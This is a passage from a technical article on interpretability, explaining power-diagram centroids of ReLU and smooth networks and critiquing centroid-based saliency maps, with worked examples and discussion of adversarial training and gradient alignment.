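The term ½‖x‖² is the same for every function, so the largest function is the one with the smallest bracketed term. That term is the adjusted distance in a power diagram with centroid a and radius r. The centroid is therefore the vector of the function's slopes, and the constant affects only the radius. For h1, the "off" function has centroid (0, 0) and radius 0, and the "on" function has centroid (1, 0) and radius −1. The two adjusted distances are equal where x1 = 1, which is where the unit switches.

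In a layer with several units, each unit chooses its own function without affecting the others. Choosing the largest function for every unit is therefore the same as choosing the combination with the largest sum. That sum is also affine, so the same algebra gives Balestriero and colleagues' result for a whole layer:

centroid = sum of the active slopes
radius = ‖centroid‖² + 2 × (sum of the active constants)

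### The hidden layer of the running network

The two hidden units can be on or off in four combinations. The last two columns give the adjusted distances from two inputs.

| Units on | Centroid | Radius | From (2, 1) | From (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| h1 only | (1, 0) | −1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| h2 only | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −0.75 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |

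Each point belongs to the cell with the smallest value in its column, so (2, 1) is in the first cell, where both units are on, and (0.5, 1) is in the third, where only h2 is on. Without the radii, the borders would be at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5, and (0.5, 1) would be equally far from (1, 1) and (0, 1). The radii move the borders to x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

Only one of these centroids, (0, 1), lies strictly inside its own region. The other three lie on borders. If h1 switched on at x1 = 3 instead of 1, the centroids would not move, but (1, 1) would lie well outside its region. The change would instead lower that region's radius from 0 to −4. A centroid is a list of slopes plotted as a point, so it generally isn't a typical input for its region.

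The regions in a layer also share weights. The slope of h1 contributes to the centroids of both (1, 1) and (1, 0), so changing it moves both. A layer of 100 ReLU units has about 10³⁰ combinations of on and off states, but the network never has to compare them because it computes each unit's state separately. Many combinations may not occur for any input. With only two inputs, for example, 100 units define at most 100 lines, which divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions.

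Different centroids can produce the same cells. Multiplying h1 by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the logits unchanged at every input, but it moves the first centroid from (1, 1) to (10, 1) and raises its radius from 0 to 81. The centroids of a hidden layer therefore depend on the weights used to implement the network's function, as well as on the function itself.

### Deeper layers

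A second layer receives the hidden values instead of x. Inside one first-layer region, those values are an affine function of the input, Ax + B. Substituting this into a second-layer function a·h + b gives

(Aᵀa)·x + (a·B + b)

Multiplying the second layer's centroids by Aᵀ therefore expresses them in the input space, which is often called pulling them back. Each first-layer region has its own A and B, and so its own power diagram, which applies only inside that region. Balestriero and colleagues call the result a power diagram subdivision.

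Suppose we add a second-layer unit g = max(0, h1 − h2) to the running example. In the space of hidden values, its centroid is (0, 0) with radius 0 when the unit is off, and (1, −1) with radius 2 when it is on. When we pull these back to the input space, the off centroid stays at (0, 0) with radius 0 in every region, while the on centroid changes from region to region.

| First-layer region | Centroid with g on | Radius | Border between on and off |
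|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 1, x2 > 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | x1 − x2 = 1 |
| x1 > 1, x2 < 0 | (1, 0) | −1 | x1 = 1 |
| x1 < 1, x2 > 0 | (0, −1) | 1 | x2 = 0 |

Only the border in the first row passes through the interior of its region, so g splits that region in two. The other two borders run along existing edges. In the fourth region both hidden units are off, and the two centroids coincide.

The final centroids and radii cannot be treated as one power diagram. At (3, 1), for example, g is on, and the correct centroid, (1, −1), is at an adjusted distance of 8. The neighbouring region below x2 = 0 has centroid (1, 0) and radius −1, which gives an adjusted distance of 6, so the distance rule would put (3, 1) in the wrong region.

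This happens because the nearest centroid belongs to the affine function with the largest total output, as completing the square shows. At (3, 1), the neighbouring region's formula, x1 − 1, gives 2, while the correct formula, x1 − x2 − 1, gives 1. A single max-affine layer always takes the largest value, but g subtracts h2, and a network that subtracts can return less than the maximum.

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) keep the names "centroid" and "radius" for whole networks for simplicity. They acknowledge that these quantities do not reconstruct the partition through the distance rule, and that a centroid is likely to lie outside its region. A theorem restated in their appendix is worded as if the whole network formed a single power diagram, but the caution in the main text is correct.

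In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, Balestriero and colleagues observed that the centroids moved away from their regions as the researchers included more layers. They also found that in standard networks, no two images from their data sets shared a region at any point in training, so the centroid of an image's region describes a neighbourhood that contains no other image from the data.

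### The centroid in one backward pass

A layer's centroid is the sum of its active slopes, or Aᵀ**1** in matrix form, where A has one row of slopes per unit and **1** is a vector of ones. Pulling it back through an earlier layer multiplies it by that layer's Aᵀ. For two layers,

A1ᵀ(A2ᵀ**1**) = (A2A1)ᵀ**1** = Jᵀ**1**

because the product of the layers' slopes is the Jacobian. More layers only add factors. The centroid of a whole network is therefore the sum of the rows of J, which is also the gradient of the sum of all the outputs:

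μ = Jᵀ**1** = ∇(f1 + f2 + … + fC)

This is the general map Jᵀv with every entry of v set to 1, so computing it takes one backward pass regardless of the number of classes. In the running example network, its value at (2, 1) is (0, 2).

One pass takes little compute, but the extra time compared with reading off a network's activations isn't always negligible. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, by Walker and colleagues, puts the extra time at around 10–15%, which fits their image model, where extracting centroids took 8.7 seconds and extracting activations took 7.8. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, their appendix reports that centroids took about five times as long as activations (2,329 seconds compared with 470).

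The radius of the region is

r = ‖μ‖² + 2(b1 + b2 + … + bC)

where the b's are the offsets of the individual outputs. They add up to the total output minus μ·x, so the same forward and backward pass provides everything needed. At (2, 1), the total output is 2 and μ·x is also 2, which makes the offsets cancel and gives a radius of 4.

The centroid and radius together give the total output, μ·x + (r − ‖μ‖²)/2. The radius supplies the one number that a saliency map lacks, which agrees with Srinivas and Fleuret's counting argument. But the total doesn't determine the individual logits, or even the predicted class. For example, a total of 2 could come from logits of 4 and −2 or from logits of −2 and 4.

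The 2019 paper uses inconsistent signs for the radius, which matters to anyone implementing its formulas. Its definition of a power diagram subtracts the radius, and its theorems for a unit and a layer give radii that fit this definition. Its theorem for deep networks reverses the sign of the radius, and a later version of the distance rule adds the radius. Either convention works if used throughout, but combining the reversed radii with the original definition would put (0.5, 1) on the border between the two cells where h1 is on, although h1 is off at that point. The formulas here subtract the radius throughout, as Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues do.

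### A linear output layer adds no cells

Balestriero and colleagues define a layer as a nonlinear operation together with any linear steps before it, so the step that produces the logits is not a complete layer, because no nonlinearity follows it. We can still treat it as a max-affine layer, but each logit is then the maximum over a single affine function, so the power diagram has one centroid and no borders.

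In the running network, this centroid is (0, 2) in the space of hidden values. It pulls back to (0, 2) in both regions where x2 is positive and to (0, 0) in both regions where x2 is negative. The inputs (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) therefore have the same centroid, (0, 2), and the same radius, 4, but the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.998 at (2, 1) and 0.5 at (0.5, 1). The hidden layer's centroids differ between these inputs, but the logit-level centroid doesn't, because the effects of h1 on the two logits cancel in the sum.

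A logit-level centroid correctly summarizes the slopes in a region but does not divide the region any further. To get new cells, we have to add the step that picks a class. This step takes the larger of f1 and f2, which is a maximum of affine functions, and its centroids are the separate class gradients. Around (2, 1), these are (3, 1) with radius 4 and (−3, 1) with radius 16. The difference between the centroids is the contrast gradient, (6, 0), which is perpendicular to the border x1 = 1, where the two logits tie.

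Balestriero and colleagues treat a final softmax as another layer that subdivides the regions, and derive the decision boundary from that subdivision. Class gradients and their differences therefore have a direct geometric role in separating classes, but the sum of the class gradients does not.

Differences between centroids also determine the borders inside the network, though no single centroid determines a border. Walker and colleagues prove that if the centroids of a chain of neighbouring regions in one layer lie on a straight line, the borders between those regions are parallel.

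### Networks without exact regions

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, generally have no regions where the Jacobian is constant. Their activation functions are smooth curves, their normalisation steps divide by the size of the signal, and their attention layers multiply values by weights that depend on the input. The original definition of a centroid requires a region with a constant Jacobian, so it generally does not apply to transformers.

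But the formula Jᵀ**1** works wherever a network has a derivative, and Walker and colleagues use it to define centroids for smooth networks. The centroid at x is the slope of the summed outputs at that point, and the affine function is the network's tangent at x, f(x) + J·δ, where δ is the change in the input. For example, suppose we smooth h1 so that its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 around x1 = 1. At the input (1, 1), the hidden layer's centroid is (0.5, 1), which isn't the centroid of any region in the original network.

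Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues argue that conclusions about piecewise-affine networks will transfer to smooth ones because Jacobians are computable for any differentiable function. This justifies using the formula on smooth networks, but results about the borders between linear regions don't apply to networks without borders. The analogy works best when each unit switches over a short distance. In a small classifier with two inputs, Walker and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative called GELU and found that the arrangement of the centroids hardly changed. That network lacks the normalisation and attention that make transformers harder to approximate.

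The tangent to any differentiable network is accurate for small enough changes, but its usefulness depends on how far that accuracy extends. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence for single transformer layers. They scaled one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size and measured how strongly the next layer counteracted it. The effect changed almost linearly with the scaling. This suggests a regular response along that one direction, but the experiment didn't measure the tangent's error for a layer or for a whole network, where errors from successive layers can add up or cancel.

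Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, asked whether a layer's Jacobian stays similar across inputs. They sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared their dominant output directions on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, but in middle layers it was around 0.5 even for prompts on the same subject.

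These scores compare the directions in which a layer's output changes, not the input changes that cause them, so a high score doesn't mean that the centroids are similar. Suppose one Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and another has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). In both cases only the first output can change, so their similarity is 1, but their centroids are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Skifstad and colleagues also used fixed Jacobians, computed once around average activations, to calculate adjustments that steer a model's output. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18%. The approximation was therefore good enough for steering, but their method measures the model's actual state at every layer and corrects for errors, whereas a saliency map has no such correction.

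*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports a match that seems much closer. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, multiplying the input by a matrix reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million. However, this matrix is not the ordinary Jacobian, because Golden treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants during the backward pass. Golden also notes that the match holds only at the exact input used.

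The Swish activation function shows the difference. It multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2 this number is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. Freezing the number gives a slope of 0.881, which reproduces the output exactly when multiplied by 2, but the true slope is 1.091. If x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, which matches the true slope, while the frozen slope would give a rise of 0.088. A centroid computed from Golden's matrix would therefore not be a sum of gradients.

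Golden also found that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input doesn't reproduce the output. The product leaves out the offset, just as gradient times input does in a ReLU network, so this mismatch doesn't show that the tangent is a poor approximation.

The surrounding text also affects a language model's Jacobian. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) compares exact local Jacobians with averaged ones in Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models, and suggests that context adds noise to the local ones and probably makes them perform worse. That variation is a nuisance when studying what a layer does in general, but it is part of what the network computes for a particular input, so it matters when explaining a single prediction.

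Another problem with centroids of part of a transformer is that they depend on the signs of the outputs being summed. Suppose two hidden values have slopes (3, 1) and (−3, 1), so the centroid is (0, 2). In many transformers, we could reverse the sign of the second value everywhere by adjusting the weights that produce and use it, without changing the model's predictions. The slopes would then be (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the centroid would be (6, 0). We couldn't do this with logits, since reversing the sign of one would change the probabilities.

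## Using centroids as saliency maps

A centroid computed from the pixels to the outputs has one entry per pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image. In 2019, Balestriero and colleagues described a centroid as the sum of the saliency maps of a layer's units. Walker and colleagues turned this into a saliency method in April 2026. They call an averaged version, the local centroid, "faithful to the behaviors" of the network.

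### The procedure

A centroid map is the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to the pixels. A local centroid averages this gradient over points sampled near the image:

local centroid(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇(f1 + f2 + … + fC)(x + zi)

Each zi is a small random displacement. Walker and colleagues compare the averaging to SmoothGrad. A local centroid is SmoothGrad applied to the sum of the outputs, apart from possible differences in how the neighbours are sampled. With enough samples, it is therefore the exact gradient of a blurred copy of that sum.

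The paper doesn't state which outputs are summed for the saliency maps, how large the neighbourhood is, or how many samples are averaged. The standard PyTorch version of ConvNeXt-L, one of its networks, returns 1,000 logits, so the formula as written would sum those. For a separate experiment on a language model, the paper reports using 256 points within a distance of 0.25.

A distance of 0.25 is very small for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in so many dimensions nearly all the points in a ball lie close to its surface. Moving from the centre of a ball of radius 0.25 to a typical point in it therefore changes a typical value by about 0.25/√150,528, or 0.0006. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of the step between adjacent levels in an ordinary image file. SmoothGrad with noise at 15% of the range moves the image a distance of about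 58. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether a local centroid describes the network at this image or over a wide range of noisy images.

Computing a centroid by summing the outputs is faster than computing the whole Jacobian, but it takes as long as computing the gradient of a single logit.

### The argument for centroid maps

Walker and colleagues describe a network as a collection of local experts, each an affine function that applies to the inputs in one linear region. The centroid summarises an expert by adding up the sensitivity of every output to each input feature. It is computed directly from the network's input-output map, so there is no separate explanatory model to fit. Walker and colleagues expect the expert in a well-trained network to "align" with its input, which would make the centroid resemble the image.

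Like every gradient, the centroid map comes from the network's function. It differs from other gradients only in giving every output a weight of 1. These weights come from the geometry of a network's layers, but that doesn't make them the right weights for explaining a classification.

Any single map also leaves out most of the Jacobian. For 1,000 classes and 150,528 pixel values, the Jacobian has about 150 million entries and the centroid has 150,528. Whether the centroid is a good summary depends on what information remains after summing over the classes.

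### What cancels in the sum

We can write each class gradient as the average of all the class gradients, m, plus a deviation dk that is specific to class k:

∇fk = m + dk

The deviations add up to zero, so the centroid is exactly C × m and contains only what the classes have in common. The contrast gradient between classes j and k is dj − dk, which doesn't contain m, so it depends only on how the two classes differ.

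In the running example at (2, 1), the average is (0, 1) and the deviations are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The centroid is (0, 2), so it leaves out x1, the input that decides the class.

Averaging over neighbours doesn't help here, because the sum of the two logits is 2h2, which doesn't depend on x1. A local centroid therefore gives x1 a score of zero for any neighbourhood and any number of samples. Averaging changes only the score for x2. With uniform noise between −2 and 2, for example, x2 ranges from −1 to 3 and h2 is active for three quarters of that range, so the local centroid is (0, 1.5).

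Both maps are faithful to the local slope of the sum of the logits (or of its blurred copy). For example, raising x2 by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.2. But a classifier doesn't use this sum to choose a class.

For the same reason, an image has only one centroid map, whichever class we want to explain. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the map is the same for "cat", "dog" and the other 998 classes. Suppose we swap the two outputs of the example network, so that f1 becomes the score for class 2 and f2 the score for class 1. The new classifier makes the opposite decision wherever x1 is above 1, but its centroids are unchanged at every input.

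The example shows that a centroid can miss the deciding input, but it doesn't show that this happens often. Its weights make the two slopes for x1 cancel exactly, which would be unusual in a trained network. With many classes, though, the predicted class can have little influence on the map even without exact cancellation. If 1,000 class gradients had equal lengths and unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between any one of them and their sum would be about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Real class gradients are related, so the actual similarity could be higher or lower. Measuring it would only require computing centroids and contrast gradients for the same images, but Walker and colleagues don't report this comparison.

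### Probabilities, softmax shifts and training

If the outputs are probabilities, the centroid is zero for every input, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. At (2, 1), the gradients of the two probabilities are (0.015, 0) and (−0.015, 0), which cancel. In practice, rounding leaves tiny non-zero values, and rescaling them to full brightness produces a picture of the rounding errors. Before computing a centroid map, it therefore helps to check whether the model's code already applies softmax.

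The map need not be zero when computed on logits, but a softmax shift can change it without changing any prediction. The shift adds the same function g(x) to every logit, which adds C∇g to the map. In the running network, the centroid at (2, 1) is (0, 2). Adding g = 5x1 to every logit changes it to (10, 2), and adding g = −x2 instead changes it to (0, 0).

A shift can in fact replace the centroids at all inputs at once. For any differentiable function G, we can choose

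g = (G − f1 − f2 − … − fC)/C

The shifted network's logits sum to G, so its centroid is ∇G wherever the original network has a gradient. The shift changes neither the output probabilities nor the deviations dk.

Single-class gradients have the same weakness, but the absolute effect is larger in the centroid because it sums the gradients of all classes. With 1,000 classes, a shift that adds 0.01 to a pixel's score in each class gradient adds 10 to its score in the centroid.

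This matters even for networks that nobody has tampered with, because the usual training loss hardly controls the sum of the logits. Suppose the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of hidden values. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is pk − yk, where yk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero across the classes. A step of plain gradient descent changes the weight from hidden value hj to logit k in proportion to (pk − yk)hj, so the changes to all the weights leaving hj also add up to zero.

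The weights leaving each hidden value therefore keep the same total throughout training. In the running example, the weights leaving h1 are 3 and −3, which total 0, and the weights leaving h2 total 2. Training the output layer by plain gradient descent would change the individual weights but not these totals, so the centroid would stay at (0, 2). The score for x1 could change only if training altered the first layer so that h2 also depended on x1.

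Common training methods depart from this. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls the totals towards zero. Adam and similar optimisers rescale each weight's step separately, so the changes no longer cancel exactly. Even so, the calculation suggests how a centroid map could trace an object without explaining the decision. The hidden values may respond to learned features of the object, while the weights that combine them in the centroid come largely from random starting values.

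Walker's group found a related cancellation in its own theory. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues work out the classifier that minimises the training loss when there is a limit on the size of its slopes and offsets. They assume that the classifier can adjust its loss on each training example independently. At a training image x, every class gradient of the ideal classifier is then a multiple of x itself. For squared-error loss, the correct class has a positive multiple and the others have zero, so the centroid is a copy of the image. For cross-entropy, the gradients are

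correct class: γ√(C − 1) × x
every other class: −γ/√(C − 1) × x

where γ is a positive constant. There are C − 1 other classes, so the sum is exactly zero. With 1,000 classes, the correct class's gradient is a perfect picture of the input, scaled by 31.6γ, and the centroid is blank.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues call this "not an issue", because it only implies that the network is linear across its last few layers on the training data. They also observe that centroids computed from intermediate layers to the output do align with those layers' inputs. This reply is reasonable for someone using centroids to monitor training, but it doesn't help with a map over an image's pixels, since those centroids have one entry per hidden value instead of one per pixel. It also weakens the expectation that a well-trained network's centroid will resemble its input, because image classifiers normally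 train with cross-entropy.

### When a summary without classes is useful

Centroids can also help with questions that don't concern a particular class, such as how a network changes during training. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between an input and its centroid, and found that it helped identify when a network began to generalise to new data and to withstand noise. This takes one backward pass per input, which is much less computation than tracking the full Jacobian.

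As they note, the centroid is a weaker test of alignment with the input than the Jacobian. If every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the input, so is the centroid, which is the sum of the rows, but the reverse doesn't hold. For the input (1, 1), a network with class gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the centroid (1, 1), which equals the input although neither row is a multiple of it. Some of their experiments avoid this problem by using networks with a single output, where the centroid and the ordinary gradient are the same.

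A class-free map can also suit a model that has no classes, such as one that turns an image into a list of features for other programs, when someone wants to know which pixels affect the list at all. A plain sum can miss some of these pixels, because a pixel that raises one feature and lowers another can get a score of zero.

Random weights avoid this cancellation. We give each output a random weight of 1 or −1, compute the map Jᵀv from these weights v, and square its entries. Averaged over many draws, the result for each input approaches the sum of its squared slopes over all the outputs. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues use random weightings in a similar way to estimate the overall size of the Jacobian during training. In the example network, equal signs give the map (0, 2) or (0, −2), and opposite signs give (6, 0) or (−6, 0). The average squares are 18 and 2, and taking square roots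 gives (4.2, 1.4). The centroid is the map from the draw in which every weight is 1.

For a classifier with softmax, we can subtract each random draw's average from its weights, so that they add up to zero. Adding the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities, then doesn't change the map either. In the running network, weights with equal signs become zeros and weights with opposite signs stay the same, so the result is (4.2, 0). This map still covers all the classes at once, but it gives nonzero scores only to inputs that can change the probabilities.

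| Weights on f1 and f2 | Map at (2, 1) | Specific to a class | Changed by a softmax shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (centroid) | (0, 2) | No | Yes |
| 1 and 0 (class gradient) | (3, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and −1 (contrast gradient) | (6, 0) | Yes | No |
| Random signs, root mean square | (4.2, 1.4) | No | Yes |
| Random signs minus their average, root mean square | (4.2, 0) | No | No |

To explain a particular prediction, we need weights that distinguish the classes. The contrast gradient uses such weights for two classes, and the same idea extends to groups of classes. In a network with classes for cats, dogs and trucks, the weights ½, ½ and −1 compare the average animal score with the truck score. We can average any of these weighted sums over neighbours, as in a local centroid. If local centroids are clear because of the averaging, a local contrast gradient would also be clear, and it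 would contain information about the class.

### The evidence from images

Walker and colleagues' main demonstration uses one photograph and ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network for classifying images. With the standard PyTorch weights, they found that the plain centroid resembled some characteristics of the photograph and that the local centroid showed them vividly. The characteristics stood out much more in the local centroid of a ConvNeXt-L with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes.

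They take the last result as evidence that the highlighted features matter to the output, because the adversarially trained network is more robust. But the comparison is between two different networks, so it shows that training affects the map's clarity. Smoother gradients could make a map clearer without making it a better account of either network's decisions. A more direct check would be to alter the highlighted pixels in one network's input and see whether its prediction changes.

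Their appendix adds a few more photographs, with maps from the standard ConvNeXt-L and from Swin-B, an image transformer. They describe the Swin-B as adversarially trained and credit its weights to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). That paper is mainly about a different method, training on unaltered images with a penalty on large input gradients, and uses adversarially trained models for comparison. Which method produced the weights matters because a gradient penalty acts directly on the quantities that the map displays.

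For a photograph of an aircraft, Walker and colleagues computed two local centroids of Swin-B, one from the pixels to a hidden layer and one from the pixels to the final outputs. The aircraft's windows appeared only in the second map, so they concluded that windows are a feature of the later layers.

Cancellation could produce the same pattern. If brightening the windows raised some values in the hidden layer and lowered others by the same total, the windows would be missing from that layer's centroid even though the layer responded to them. In the running example, cancellation hides a feature from the full network's centroid instead. At (2, 1), the hidden layer's centroid is (1, 1), which includes x1, while the full network's centroid is (0, 2), which doesn't. The output layer uses x1 to decide the class, but the reasoning used for the windows would imply that it discards x1. A map built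 from squared slopes would be safer for comparing layers, because squared slopes can't cancel.

Walker and colleagues also computed local centroids for networks with random weights and found the maps uninformative. The maps must therefore depend on something learned in training, not on the architecture alone. The test doesn't show that what the network learned is specific to the prediction, since a map of features common to all classes would also disappear with random weights.

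All of this evidence is visual. The paper reports no numerical score for the faithfulness of the saliency maps and doesn't compare them with class gradients or SmoothGrad maps for the same images. The comparison with SmoothGrad matters most, because a local centroid already includes SmoothGrad's averaging. If SmoothGrad for the predicted class produced an equally clear picture, summing the outputs would have removed the information about the class without improving the map. Walker and colleagues call for tests on more architectures and a wider range of inputs.

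### The evidence from hidden layers

Most of the paper is about a broader idea, the Linear Centroids Hypothesis, and uses centroids of hidden layers. Researchers often assume that a network represents a feature, such as whiskers or the colour red, as a direction among its activations, the values of its hidden units. Walker and colleagues object that a feature can show up in the activations even if the network doesn't use it. They propose looking for directions among the centroids instead, because a centroid describes what the network does to an input rather than where the input lies.

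One simple example is a network that classifies points as inside or outside a star. For inputs sampled along the star's edges, the centroids fell into distinct lines. This network has only one output, so its centroid is an ordinary gradient, and a gradient near a decision boundary tends to be perpendicular to it. The result supports using gradients to find features, but it can't show whether summing several outputs helps.

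The experiment most relevant to saliency used FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. Walker and colleagues tinted each image with one of ten colours, varied how closely the colour matched the type of clothing, and trained convolutional networks to classify the clothes. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the colour from the activations or the centroids. The probe could predict the colour from the activations even when colour was unrelated to the label, but it could predict it from the centroids only to the extent that colour was useful for the task.

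This is encouraging for gradients in general. If a network's slopes don't change with colour, its centroids can't reveal the colour, and neither can its class gradients or contrast gradients. The experiment doesn't test whether those gradients would do as well as centroids.

A probe's failure to read the colour also doesn't prove that the network ignores it. A purely linear classifier has the same slopes for every input, so a probe trained on its centroids could do no better than guessing, even if the classifier relied entirely on colour. The probe detects whether centroids differ between inputs, whereas a saliency map depends on the individual entries of one centroid. In the linear example, the entries for the colour channels could be large, and the map could correctly show that colour matters.

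In another experiment, Walker and colleagues compared DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision transformers trained without class labels. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the activations and the centroids of each transformer's last multi-layer perceptron block, which processes each position separately. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and describes each input with a few of them. Most features in DINOv2's centroid dictionary had close matches in DINOv3's. In the activation dictionaries, many of the best matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and Walker and colleagues interpret the unmatched features as spurious.

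The comparison needs care because two networks can represent the same information in different hidden coordinates, and Walker and colleagues don't describe a step that aligns the two models' coordinates. High similarity could also arise if all the centroids shared a large common component. Repeating the matching with dictionaries built from shuffled data would show how much similarity to expect from such causes.

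Other results for DINOv2 avoid this difficulty because they involve only one model. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the centroid dictionary led to more accurate classification of new images than the activation dictionary, and more of its features were active on those images. For an image of a white golf ball with black text, the eight images that were most similar according to the centroid dictionary all showed that kind of ball, while the activation dictionary also returned orange ones. These results suggest that centroids carry useful information about what kind of image a network is processing, but they don't show which pixels that information came from.

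The language-model experiments say even less about pixels, but one of them checks centroids against a known causal effect. Clement and Joseph had shown in 2023, by altering neurons one at a time, that a neuron in the 31st layer of GPT-2 Large makes the model predict the word "an". Walker and colleagues gave the model a prompt about picking a pear and then an apple, which should end in "an". They scored each neuron in that layer by how much altering it changes the block's centroid, relative to the centroid's length:

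score = average of ‖μ − μ′‖ / ‖μ‖

Here μ is the original centroid, μ′ is the centroid after the change, and the average is over the 256 neighbouring points. The known neuron was at about the 99.8th percentile, so only about ten of the layer's 5,120 such neurons scored as high or higher. The ranking stayed stable when the neighbourhood size changed.

That would be a useful way to narrow a search, but the test involved one neuron whose importance was already known. The score can also miss an important unit when effects cancel. In the running network at (2, 1), h1 alone decides the class, but setting it to zero leaves the full network's centroid at (0, 2), so h1 gets a score of 0. Setting h2 to zero changes the centroid to (0, 0), so h2 gets a score of 1.

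Walker and colleagues built probes from the 12th layer of Llama-3.1-8B by taking the difference between two groups of texts in either their average centroids or their average activations. The texts weren't factual statements, and the groups differed only in whether they were likely or unlikely under the model. The centroid probes generalised better than the activation probes to true and false statements. Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. A more cautious reading is that the direction separating likely from unlikely text also helps separate true from false statements, and does so better in centroids than in activations at this layer. Because each probe uses averages over many texts, it could perform well even if individual centroids would make poor saliency maps.

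## How training changes what the maps look like

The clearest centroid map in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* came from an adversarially trained network, and ordinary class gradients are also clearer on such networks. On a standard image classifier, these gradients often look like scattered dots, while on a network with the same architecture but different training, they can show the outline of a dog. Both maps are correct gradients, so the difference comes from the functions the two networks learned.

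### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when someone alters an image slightly to mislead it. For each training image x with label y, an algorithm searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, moving no pixel by more than a limit ε. The network then trains on the altered image, so it minimises the average of

max over |δi| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

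The search usually takes several small steps that increase the loss, returning any pixel that has moved too far to the limit.

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, such a change can reduce one class's lead over another by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in their contrast gradient. In the running network at (2, 1), the lead is 6 and the contrast gradient is (6, 0), so with ε = 0.5 the lead can fall by up to 3. An attacker can exploit a slope at any pixel, even one that doesn't help classify real images. Training therefore reduces slopes that add little to accuracy, which removes many of the scattered dots.

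The adversarial loss, like the ordinary one, depends only on probabilities. It therefore directly affects the differences between class gradients but not the part they all share, which is the only part a centroid contains.

### Alignment between an image and its gradient

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a geometric explanation for the clearer maps. They define robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest input with a different label. For a linear two-class classifier with gradient g and no constant, this is

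distance = |x·g| / ‖g‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. They call |x·g| / ‖g‖ the alignment. For the image (3, 4), whose length is 5, a gradient of (1, 0) puts the boundary at a distance of 3. A gradient of (3, 4) puts it at 5, the largest distance possible. The most robust linear classifier for an image therefore has a gradient that looks like the image.

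Constant offsets weaken this connection. In the running network at (2, 1), the alignment of the contrast gradient is 12/6 = 2, but the boundary at x1 = 1 is only 1 away because the offsets reduce class 1's lead from 12 to 6. For ReLU networks in general, Etmann and colleagues estimate the distance by extending the local affine formula to the boundary, and prove that this estimate is at most the alignment plus a term for the offsets.

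To test the idea, they trained networks on handwritten digits and ImageNet with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, and varied the penalty's strength to get different levels of robustness. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both data sets, though it levelled off for digits. For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on digits but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The signed product x·g on ImageNet was centred near zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. More robust networks had products of larger magnitude, both positive and negative.

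A gradient that resembles a single photograph is therefore poor evidence that the network is robust at that photograph. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. A network might correctly recognise a digit partly by the absence of a stroke, but if black pixels are coded as zero, the gradient at those pixels adds nothing to the product x·g.

### Slopes that lead away from real images

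A second explanation starts from the thin surface that realistic images occupy within the space of all pixel values. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove that two fractions are equal for very small Gaussian noise. The first is the mean squared change in the output when noise leads only off the surface, divided by the mean squared change when noise leads in all directions. The second is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface.

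Tiny noise u changes the output by g·u, where g is the gradient. The square of this change averages σ²‖g‖², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If we keep only the part of the noise that leads off the surface, the average is σ² times the squared length of the part of g that points off the surface. A network therefore ignores small changes that lead off the surface exactly when its gradient lies along the surface.

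The lender's formula from the discussion of altered networks shows how training can produce this property. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so adding k × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score changes no real decision. With k = 0, about 0.2% of the gradient's squared length points off the surface, and with k = 1,000, more than 99.9999% does. The training loss is the same for all these versions, but a penalty on the squared length of the gradient distinguishes them. If only k varies, the penalty is smallest at k = −0.034, where the gradient is about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03). Anders and colleagues get the same gradient by projecting onto the surface after training.

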